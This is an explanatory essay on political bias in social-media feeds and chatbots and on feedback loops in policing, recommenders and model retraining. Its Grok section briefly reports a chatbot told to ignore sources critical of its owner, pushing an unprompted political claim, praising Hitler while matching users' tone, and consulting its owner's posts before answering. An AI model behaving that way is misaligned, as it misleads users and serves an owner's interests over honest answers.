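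Xu and colleagues avoid that problem by having the model write the whole answer first. The platform then inserts labelled ads, submitted in advance, between the passages. Advertisers bid on broad categories such as hotels or airlines and never see the user's question. An irrelevant ad can still interrupt the answer, but it can't change the recommendation. The platform would also have the original answer for every conversation, so an auditor could check that only the ads were added.

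## Political interests of owners and governments

The owner of a feed or chatbot may want something other than money from it, such as votes for a candidate. A government may want to stop people learning about a massacre. But a political tilt in a system's output doesn't prove that anyone intended it, because training data and engagement targets can each produce one by accident.

Suppose a feed scores each post as

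$$\text{score} = E + b$$

where *E* is the predicted engagement and *b* is a bonus that the operator gives to one political side. If right-wing posts have an average *E* of 0.30 and left-wing posts 0.20, the right gets more space even when *b* is 0. To detect a bonus, researchers would have to compare right-wing and left-wing posts with the same *E*, just as they would compare a shop's own product with an equally relevant rival.

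Outsiders rarely know *E*, so they rely on indirect evidence. An owner can't have caused a political tilt that existed before they bought the platform. If a tilt disappears when researchers compare accounts that post in a similar style, engagement probably explains it. A sudden jump in one account's reach suggests a new rule, especially if the account's posts haven't changed. Leaked documents and published instructions can be more conclusive. With chatbots, researchers can also compare a model before and after its developer tuned it.

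### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best evidence that a feed's political slant can change people's political opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users of X to either the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological one, and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

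The study was effectively two experiments. About half of the 1,206 participants who had been using the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and about half of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithm switched it off. The last two columns show the effect of each switch in percentage points.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
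|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects in every case, while none of the effects of switching it off were significant. Switching it on moved a combined index of political attitudes slightly to the right, by 0.12 standard deviations. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other one.

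The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 8.7 points for Republican priorities. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to compare parties reliably.

Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose only from 32% to 33%. The share from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, and the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

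The experiment does not show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed had about five times as many likes, which is consistent with the algorithm selecting posts for engagement. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promoted engaging political content, which happened to be conservative in that setting.

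### Why switching off didn't reverse the shift

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments to the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, including those of conservative activists, and some users start to follow those activists. Users who later switch the algorithm off still follow these accounts, so their chronological feed contains everything the accounts post.

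People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. At the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds would have had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off didn't change the mix of accounts they followed.

The researchers didn't assign people to follow particular accounts, so they can't prove that following activists changed anyone's opinions. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older and more often white and college-educated than those using the algorithm. Adjusting for such traits made little difference, but the two groups may also have differed in ways the survey didn't measure. A small sample is unlikely to explain the null result, since three times as many people took part in the switching-off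 experiment.

### The Meta experiments of 2020

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had seemed to show that feed algorithms don't affect political attitudes. From October to December 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. They gave some a chronological feed and left the rest with the usual algorithm, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

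The chronological feed had more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. People who used it spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and knowledge didn't change significantly. In a second experiment, removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds also left attitudes unchanged, though it made people less informed about the news.

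The Meta experiments' finding of no significant effect doesn't exclude a small one. Cunningham (2023) argues that the results rule out effects larger than about 0.03 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift four times that size after switching X's algorithm on, so the Meta experiments could have detected a similar one.

But the Meta experiments tested only switching the algorithm off, which had no clear political effect on X either. Most Facebook users in 2020 had already spent years with the algorithm and followed accounts it had shown them. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, although nobody has shown that switching Facebook's algorithm on would change people's views. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's normal feed during the study, so the algorithm tested may have differed from the usual one.

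Meta's involvement could raise doubts about the findings. But the company could reject research questions only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

### Twitter's tilt before Musk

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, but its algorithm already favoured the right in 2020. When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group of nearly two million people with users of the ranked feed. Several of the researchers worked for Twitter. For a set of tweets *T*, they measured amplification as

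$$A(T) = \frac{\text{share of ranked-feed users who saw } T}{\text{share of chronological-feed users who saw } T} - 1$$

Between April and August 2020, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party in six of seven countries. Amplification of 100% means that ranking doubled the audience. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. There was no significant difference in Germany.

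But when Huszár and colleagues measured amplification for each politician separately, it was unrelated to party. Both results can be true because some users may see more than one politician from the same party. In a hypothetical example, two parties have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 10 of 100 users in the chronological feed, with no overlap. Ranking doubles each politician's audience to 20. Party A then reaches 30 people if 10 of them see both its politicians, while party B reaches 40 if nobody sees both of its politicians.

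| Party | Reach of each politician | Party's reach, chronological | Party's reach, ranked | Party's amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 → 20 | 20 | 30 | 50% |
| B | 10 → 20 | 20 | 40 | 100% |

Huszár and colleagues found a tilt on the party measure but not on the individual measure. The party measure is better for estimating how many voters hear from each side, while the individual measure is better for testing whether the algorithm treats similar politicians alike.

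Musk didn't own Twitter in 2020, so he can't have caused the tilt that year. Conservatives at the time often accused Twitter's management of favouring the left, so a deliberate boost for the right is unlikely. Huszár and colleagues didn't identify the cause, but suggested that it may be that parties use Twitter differently.

### Agitating posts and the owner's attention

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in data from February 2023, a few months after Musk's purchase. They reused the paired feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected and counted how many people saw each account in each feed. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones to balance the sample politically.

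In the feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents, right-leaning accounts gained from the algorithm and left-leaning accounts lost. Democrats saw right-leaning accounts about twice as often as the accounts they followed would predict.

The researchers then compared 2,667 accounts, adjusting for posting style, verification status and contact with Musk. Posting tweets that stir up conflict and getting a reply or retweet from Musk were each associated with greater reach. Tweets that stir up conflict made up an average of 30% of right-leaning accounts' tweets and 22% of left-leaning accounts'. Musk had interacted with 17% of the right-leaning accounts and 4% of the left-leaning ones.

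After these adjustments, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones. Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that right-leaning accounts may have benefited from their behaviour and Musk's attention rather than their ideology. However, left-leaning accounts still lost reach relative to neutral ones after the same adjustments, so some of the gap between left and right remains unexplained.

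Adjusting for Musk's attention also doesn't rule out his influence as owner. If he promotes political allies by replying to them, his attention is one way his politics affects the feed. The study can't establish cause either, since Musk may reply to accounts that are already becoming popular.

Researchers can remove users' own preferences from the comparison by creating test accounts. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 of them on X in October 2024, shortly before the US presidential election (*Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, 2024). Accounts that followed left-wing or right-wing sources saw more from their own side. The 30 accounts that followed nobody saw right-leaning users more often than left-leaning ones among the most recommended accounts. This is evidence of a default tilt to the right, but the tilt could come from a deliberate boost or from the engagement of X's other users, which the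 algorithm has to rely on when it knows nothing about a new account.

*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025), an audit of X's default feed, found that it showed more content from the far-right AfD than from any other party, and suggested that AfD politicians' posts may get more likes and retweets. In 2020, Huszár and colleagues found that far-right parties, including the AfD, generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties did. These findings don't prove that the algorithm changed, because the German audit measured each party's share of the feed, whereas Huszár and colleagues measured its gain over a chronological feed.

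### Did the company boost Musk's posts?

The evidence of deliberate intervention is stronger for Musk's own account. On 12 February 2023, a tweet by President Biden about the Super Bowl got about 29 million views, while Musk's got 9.1 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which drew on interviews and internal documents, reported that about 80 people then worked on the problem. By the next afternoon, Twitter had multiplied the scores of Musk's tweets by 1,000 and exempted them from a rule that stops one account from flooding the feed. The company later lowered the multiplier, according to Platformer.

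Outside data fit the report. Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology found that views of Musk's tweets rose by 737% in the hours when the change reportedly happened (Nickels, 2023, *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach*). Musk called the story "bogus" and said that his likes and views over six months disproved it (Fortune, 2023), though he acknowledged a brief bug (Engadget, 2023, *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy*). A bug could explain a short jump in views, but it would not explain the internal documents.

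Efstratiou and colleagues' data cover 11 to 27 February, a period that includes the reported boost. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 matched participants and in the algorithmic feeds of 179. The next most widely shown account, President Biden's, appeared in 74 chronological feeds and 68 algorithmic feeds.

The evidence for a second boost is weaker. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% after he endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024, compared with 57% for other prominent political accounts. They can't confirm the cause without access to X's systems. Musk had just become a major figure in the campaign, so more people may have wanted to read his posts.

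### Grok's instructions

Chatbots can provide more direct evidence of an owner's choices, because operators write many of their instructions in plain language. In February 2025, users found that the system prompt for Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The company removed the line, and an xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval.

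In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. Musk had promoted the same claim. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, and the company then started publishing Grok's prompts. The replies came from a deliberate instruction, though the public evidence doesn't show that Musk ordered it.

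Two months later, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI had recently told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company blamed different instructions, which told Grok to be engaging and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. On that account, the posts resulted from both a deliberate choice and an engagement goal, because Grok copied extremist views from the users it was trying to engage.

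The New York Times (2025), in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, tested Grok on 41 political questions as xAI revised the chatbot's instructions. By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. Changing a model's instructions can therefore shift its political answers without new training data, but not always in one direction.

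Grok 4, released that month, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before it answered questions about controversial subjects. When the software developer Simon Willison asked it to choose between Israel and Palestine, it looked up what Musk had written about the conflict. Willison found no instruction to do this in the prompt. xAI said the model could identify xAI as its maker and searched for the views of the company or its owner. An owner's opinions can thus influence a chatbot even without an instruction to consult them. xAI changed the prompt to discourage such searches.

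### Chinese models under state rules

The Chinese government openly requires political control of chatbots. Rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. A 2024 technical standard describes how companies should test for this. They need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They also need at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those.

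The second requirement discourages companies from blocking every question about politics. A model that has to answer a question about Chinese history but can't mention a banned event will leave the event out, so researchers need to look for omissions as well as refusals.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate.

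Censored training data could explain some of the differences between Chinese and American models, because the Chinese web contains little about banned subjects. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the models the same questions in Chinese and English. The differences between Chinese and American models were larger than the differences between languages, which suggests that developers' later interventions matter more than the language of the data. The comparison isn't perfect, since companies may also have removed English texts before training.

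In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had trained further to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. The new version answered them, and its scores on general reasoning tests barely changed. This shows that companies can undo much of a model's censorship when its weights are public. The result doesn't prove that the original training data were complete, because the further training also supplied facts.

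The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The agency had a political interest in the comparison, but Pan and Xu's results are consistent with its finding.

### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States doesn't censor chatbots in this way, but it has used its buying power to influence them. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and are politically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

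The order cites a real failure from February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of historical figures with the wrong race or sex. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to exclude requests for which this made no sense. The bias therefore came from a deliberate choice, though Google hadn't intended the false pictures.

The order's definition of neutrality is itself political. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology, and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that distort AI. It names no comparable idea from the right. A company could please the government by avoiding findings about racial discrimination, even accurate ones, including some of the evidence on hospital risk scores and job ads.

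In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the principles. Contracts for language models must include them, and companies must supply basic documents, such as a summary of how the model was trained, and give users a way to report biased answers. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance lets companies comply largely through disclosure and doesn't require them to reveal a model's weights. It covers only what the government buys, but a company may prefer to adjust one model for everybody rather than maintain a separate version for officials.

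### Company tests and independent ones

AI companies report that their chatbots are close to even-handed. In October 2025, OpenAI described a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It checked for faults such as stating political opinions, covering only one side or dismissing the user's view. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed political bias. That figure covers all conversations, most of which are not about politics, so the share of political answers that are biased must be higher.

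Anthropic published a different test the following month that used 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposite political positions, such as one essay for a policy and one against it. A language model then judged whether the two answers were equally helpful.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
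| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Independent researchers have found more slant. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned left. Asking a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted.

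These findings don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic measured whether a model helps equally with requests from both sides, while Westwood and colleagues measured how its answers sound when the question takes no side. A chatbot could write equally good essays for and against gun control and still lean left when someone asks what the law should be. The studies also used different judges. A language model may share the slant it is supposed to detect, and human readers may mistake an unwelcome fact for bias.

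Multiple-choice questionnaires are less reliable than either method. Röttger and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that models gave different answers depending on whether the researchers forced them to choose an option, and people using chatbots seldom force such a choice.

### The problem of a neutral baseline

The complaint that AI leans left is strongest when applied to chatbots. Readers from both parties notice the slant, and evidence suggests that developers' tuning contributes to it. David Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots and found that most of their answers were left of centre. Untuned models scored near the centre on average, though their answers were often incoherent. If the slant came only from web text, it should have appeared before tuning. Millions of people consult the same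 few chatbots, so even a small slant could matter more than a newspaper's.

Tuning can produce a political slant that nobody intended. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, and the models still leaned left. The datasets of true statements may have contained a hidden slant, or the models may have learned in earlier training to associate accuracy with left-wing positions. If that association reflects real differences in accuracy on factual questions, correcting the slant could make a chatbot less accurate.

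The strongest complaint that AI leans right concerns social media feeds. Twitter's ranking boosted right-wing parties more than left-wing ones in 2020, and a randomised experiment found that X's algorithm moved opinions to the right. Users may keep following accounts they discovered through the algorithm even after they stop using it. X's owner is a partisan donor who can change the ranking at any time, and insiders reported that he had done so for his own posts.

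Some conservatives see the opposite tilt in the same feed. In *Can't Blame Jack Dorsey This Time*, published on the conservative site NewsBusters, Schneider (2025) alleged that X still favoured liberals, including members of Congress. The randomised evidence suggests that the algorithm favours conservatives, but the direction of bias can depend on the baseline. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, conservative posts made up 31.3% of political posts in the chronological feed and 34.2% in the algorithmic one. The algorithm therefore tilted the feed to the right compared with what people chose to follow, but it also moved a mostly liberal feed slightly closer to neutrality if that means equal space for both sides.

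Even deciding which content is left-wing requires judgement. Huszár and colleagues used two organisations' ratings of American news sources. With one set, ranking amplified the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left. With the other, it amplified the partisan left noticeably less than the remaining partisan categories, which differed little from each other. The two organisations agreed about most right-wing sources but often disagreed about which left-leaning ones were neutral.

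A chatbot has no equivalent of a chronological feed against which to measure bias. Giving both sides equal space works for a dispute about values, such as whether to ban abortion, but it would mislead people about whether vaccines cause autism. Matching public opinion would make a chatbot's answers vary by country, and matching expert opinion would reproduce any slant among the experts. Paired requests avoid part of this problem because they test whether a chatbot applies the same standard to both sides without defining the political centre. They can't detect a false statement that the chatbot repeats to everyone, so an audit also needs questions with known answers, including some whose answers embarrass the owner or the government.

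## How biased outputs become the next training data

A bias can outlast its original cause, because many systems help produce the data that their successors learn from. A system decides which district the police visit, which applicant gets an interview or which song a listener hears. Someone records what happened, and the next version learns from that record, which contains nothing about the districts, applicants and songs that the system passed over.

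### Two districts

Suppose a city divides its patrols between districts A and B in proportion to the incidents that patrols recorded in the last round. A patrol finds an incident 11% of the time in A and 10% of the time in B. If *s* is A's share of the patrols, then

$$\frac{s_{t+1}}{1-s_{t+1}} = \frac{0.11}{0.10}\cdot\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}$$

Each round multiplies A's odds by 1.1. Starting from an even split, the shares become:

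| Round | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 76% | 24% |
| 24 | 91% | 9% |
| 48 | 99% | 1% |

Dividing patrols in proportion to the true rates would give A only 52% of them. If the rates are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the split never changes. A city that began by sending 70% of its patrols to A out of prejudice would keep finding 70% of its incidents there, and the figures would appear to support the policy.

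### The urn model of policing

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a similar loop with a different rule. In its model, a city has one officer, who visits one district a day. An urn holds a ball for every incident on record, coloured by district. The officer draws a ball to choose the district, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if the visit uncovers an incident.

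If the two districts have rates of 10% and 11%, the officer provably ends up visiting only the second. If the rates are equal, the split of visits settles at a random value that depends on the balls in the urn at the start and on the early draws. An officer who chose districts at random would learn the true rates.

The urn changes far more slowly than the first example because it counts all past records instead of only the last round's. Ignoring chance, the odds grow only in proportion to the 0.1 power of the quieter district's number of balls. If the districts start even, that number must grow ten-billion-fold before the odds reach 10 to 1, so with rates this close, no police force would reach the limit described in the proof.

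Discarding old records speeds up the feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues simulated drug policing in Oakland, California, with each record having a 1% chance of disappearing every day. They compared the two districts with the most recorded incidents. Estimated drug use justified sending 57% of patrols to the first, but the simulation eventually sent all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on patrols, reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

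Their correction discards records in proportion to how often the police visit. If 90% of patrols go to A, the city drops 90% of A's incident records and 10% of B's. A's records then grow at 0.9 × 0.1 × its true rate, and B's at 0.1 × 0.9 × its true rate, so only the true rates affect the comparison. When the researchers filtered the input to PredPol, a commercial policing program, in this way, its predictions moved close to the estimated rates but remained noisy.

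All of this evidence comes from simulated patrols. The correction also assumes that a visit uncovers crime at the true rate in every district. If officers search people more readily in district A, the filter will not remove that bias. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) argues more generally that correcting biased data seems to require knowing how the measurement is biased, or what unbiased data would look like.

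### Songs that nobody hears

A recommender system can't collect clicks on items it doesn't show. Suppose a music app plays each of two new songs to ten listeners, and from then on always recommends the one with the higher click rate. In the long run, listeners would click on song A 10% of the time and song B 12%. B still has a 28% chance of getting no clicks in its trial (0.88<sup>10</sup>). If that happens and A gets at least one click, A's measured rate will always be above B's zero, so the app will never play B again.

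Popularity bias is a tendency to favour already popular items more than people's tastes justify. Xu and colleagues (2023) and Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that recommendation models reinforced mainstream preferences and neglected rarely shown items, according to HackerNoon's *how machine learning models amplify bias during training*. Similarly, in the sharing model of Germano and colleagues, highly ranked news gets the clicks that keep it highly ranked.

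### Ratings that make themselves true

Ratings on service platforms can also affect people's behaviour. *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings* (Smit and Santos, 2026) simulates providers who choose between careful work, which takes effort, and careless work. Customers sometimes rate a marginalised provider's careful work as bad, which makes that provider less likely to get the next job. Providers in that group therefore gain less from careful work.

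In one case, customers wrongly recorded 30% of the marginalised group's careful work as poor, and the platform reserved five of the ten places on each list for well-rated providers. The dominant group mostly worked carefully, but the marginalised group did not. Customers' bias had led the marginalised group to provide the kind of poor service that customers had falsely recorded. When the platform reserved all ten places for well-rated providers, both groups had enough reason to work carefully.

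That remedy also excludes people whose good work customers wrongly rated as poor. Beyond a certain point, reserving more places improved customers' experience but widened the gap between the groups' payoffs. Giving some of those places to well-rated members of the marginalised group narrowed the gap with almost no effect on customers. This helped even when the platform had only a rough estimate of the rating bias.

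Field data show that ratings can also correct a bias. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (Lambin and Palikot, 2026) found that new minority drivers on a French ridesharing platform earned 11.6% less than otherwise similar drivers, but the gap nearly vanished as reviews accumulated. When a railway strike raised demand and sped up reviewing, minority newcomers gained the most. Passengers had expected worse rides from these drivers than they later reported.

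The two results differ because the prejudice enters at different points. On the French platform, it mainly affected expectations before the ride, and reviews supplied better information. In the simulation, it distorts the reviews themselves. Even on the French platform, drivers charged less and worked harder until they had enough reviews to counter the prejudice.

Even honest ratings can sustain a disparity between groups if they go out of date. Smit and Santos describe a model by Che and colleagues in which customers hire one group more often, so its ratings are more recent. Customers therefore trust that group more and keep hiring it.

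### Language models trained on machine-written text

Text produced by language models enters the training data of later models through the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026, 24% of crawlable pages contained text written or edited by AI. The share ranged from 11.6% on the most central sites to 27.5% on the least connected ones.

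Chance alone can remove rare content from model-generated text. If one passage in 1,000 uses a certain dialect word, even a model that has learned this frequency perfectly will leave the word out of about 37% of 1,000-passage samples. A later model trained only on one of those samples can't learn the word. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) points out that rare words and constructions are often what makes a dialect distinctive.

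Sampling settings can speed up the loss. Operators often run a model at a temperature *T* below 1, which makes its likeliest choices likelier still. With two options, the odds in the output become

$$\text{odds}_{\text{output}} = (\text{odds}_{\text{learned}})^{1/T}$$

Suppose 60% of human-written biographies of surgeons describe a man, and each model learns its training data exactly. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, each round of training on the previous model's outputs squares the odds, so the share of men rises to 69%, 84% and then 96%. At a temperature of 1, it would stay at 60% on average. Taori and Hashimoto's *Data Feedback Loops* likewise found that amplification depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

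Fresh human text limits the drift, but some exaggeration can remain even when it prevents a runaway loop. If half of each round's biographies are new and written by people, the share of men settles at 75% instead of approaching 100%. If nine-tenths are, it settles at 61%. These figures come from the balance condition used in *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026).

#### What the experiments found

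Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested how bias changes when a model trains on its own output, using a small Qwen model and 27,752 biographies from 28 professions. The model trained first on the human biographies, then for five rounds on versions it had largely written itself, each beginning with the first 30 tokens of a human one. Their combined measure of the equal-opportunity gap between men and women rose from 13.2 to 19.4, while perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6.

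The researchers conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of damage appear. In the first round, the gap rose to 15.8 while scores on a general knowledge exam barely moved, which fits this conclusion. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, which may have become easier to predict. The exam score had also fallen from 42% to 32% by the fifth round, when guessing would score about 25%.

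In one setup, where the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples, the gap grew to 18.8 in the second round but returned to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model scored no better than guessing on the exam, so the gap probably shrank because the model had become worse for everyone.

For an experiment with celebrity faces in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained image generators on pictures from earlier generators and classifiers on labels from earlier classifiers. Accuracy fell by 15%, and the minority group disappeared from the generated images.

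Counting a group's members can miss an earlier stage of this loss. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained a generator of clothing pictures for six rounds, adding noise to its outputs between rounds. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had caused the classifier to label pictures of other things as bags. A dataset could similarly keep its quota of dialect texts while losing the ones that real speakers would recognise.

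#### How much human data is enough?

Many alarming results come from experiments that throw away all earlier data after each round of training. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this unrealistic, because new machine text joins the old human text on the web. When data accumulate this way, average error doesn't grow without limit. They still expect some rare content to disappear, though they say it is unclear how much will be lost or how fast.

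*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' conclusion, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. Neither result shows what happens to a minority when the average is stable.

Marchi and colleagues give a guarantee that covers rare content. Let μ be the number of fresh human passages for each machine-written one, and δ the probability of the rarest kind of passage. At a temperature of 1, their condition implies

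$$\mu > \frac{2}{\delta^2}$$

For content that appears once in 1,000 passages, meeting this condition takes over two million human passages for every machine-written one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a much lower ratio may be enough. It is too strict to use as a recipe, but it shows how quickly the ratio needed for the guarantee rises as content gets rarer.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that small languages will be harmed first. Machine text is cheap to produce in any language, while human writing in small languages is scarce and costly to collect, so they expect these languages to have a higher proportion of machine text. Visokay and colleagues' estimates don't yet support this, since AI text is more common on English pages than on pages in other languages. But those estimates could average all other languages together, and a few small ones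 could still have a high proportion. It may also take less machine text to harm a small language.

### How the three sources join

A revenue target can create an imbalance in data even when two groups behave identically. Suppose a music app starts by promoting equal numbers of songs in two languages, A and B, and listeners play 10% of the promoted songs in each. Advertisers pay 10% more to appear beside songs in A. If the app divides promotion according to last month's advertising revenue, the ratio of promoted songs in A to those in B grows by 10% a month. After two years, 91% of the promoted songs are in A, as in the policing example.

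The app's next model learns mostly from listeners to A, so it may serve listeners to B less well. If poorer recommendations cut the play rate for B from 10% to 9%, the monthly multiplier rises from 1.1 to 1.22. Some listeners to B may also leave the app. Wyllie and colleagues call this disparity amplification, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a model of it in which the people stay the same but each group's share of the users changes. An engineer who saw only the final dataset would see ordinary under-representation and might not suspect that advertising prices caused it.

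Researchers have mostly measured the steps in this process one at a time. Randomised experiments show that an engagement target changes what people see. Gauthier and colleagues also traced the effect on X to which accounts people chose to follow. In advertising, the platform's prediction of who will like a picture may come from reactions to ads that it previously delivered unevenly. Laboratory experiments show that a model retrained on its own output can become more biased.

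The evidence for the complete chain, from a revenue target to a retrained and more biased product, comes from models and simulations. The French ridesharing data are the best field evidence here of how a disparity changes as records accumulate, and they show it shrinking. A feedback loop can widen or narrow a disparity, so its effect has to be measured in each system.

### Breaking the loop

Random exploration gives every district, song or applicant some chance of being observed, whatever the past record. X's rule for boosting little-seen posts works partly this way. If listeners play 10% of an app's best recommendations and 2% of random songs, the app loses 4% of its plays by giving 5% of its recommendation slots to random songs. In policing or welfare, the burden falls on people whom officials investigate without any particular reason. Exploration can also be slow. Officials would need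 to make about 7,500 random visits to each district before the difference between rates of 11% and 10% was twice its standard error.

Correcting for exposure requires no extra visits but uses the data less efficiently. When patrols are split 90/10 and crime rates are equal, Ensign and colleagues' filter keeps only 18% of the records. A city could instead keep every record and weight it by the inverse of its district's share of patrols, but estimates based on few records would stay noisy, as they do when a small group's examples are reweighted. Weighting can't correct for a place that nobody visits, so this method still needs some exploration.

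For language models, the easiest precaution is to keep the human text that developers collected before machine writing became common, and add new text to it instead of replacing it. Schaeffer and colleagues say that leading laboratories already have such collections. But the collections age, and Jarvis and colleagues warn that models which repeat older usage can undo a community's efforts to reclaim a word or change its meaning.

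Newer text needs a record of its source from publication, because software can't reliably identify the source later. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of the machine-written non-English passages in a multilingual benchmark. Mistaking human writing for machine output would delete genuine writing in uncommon dialects. Keeping source records requires cooperation from publishers and AI companies, and records that identify individual writers put those writers' privacy at risk.

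Developers can also pay people for new text. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that producing a large model's training text at conservative wages would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. The communities that most need new text, because they have little on the web, are also the least able to pay for it.
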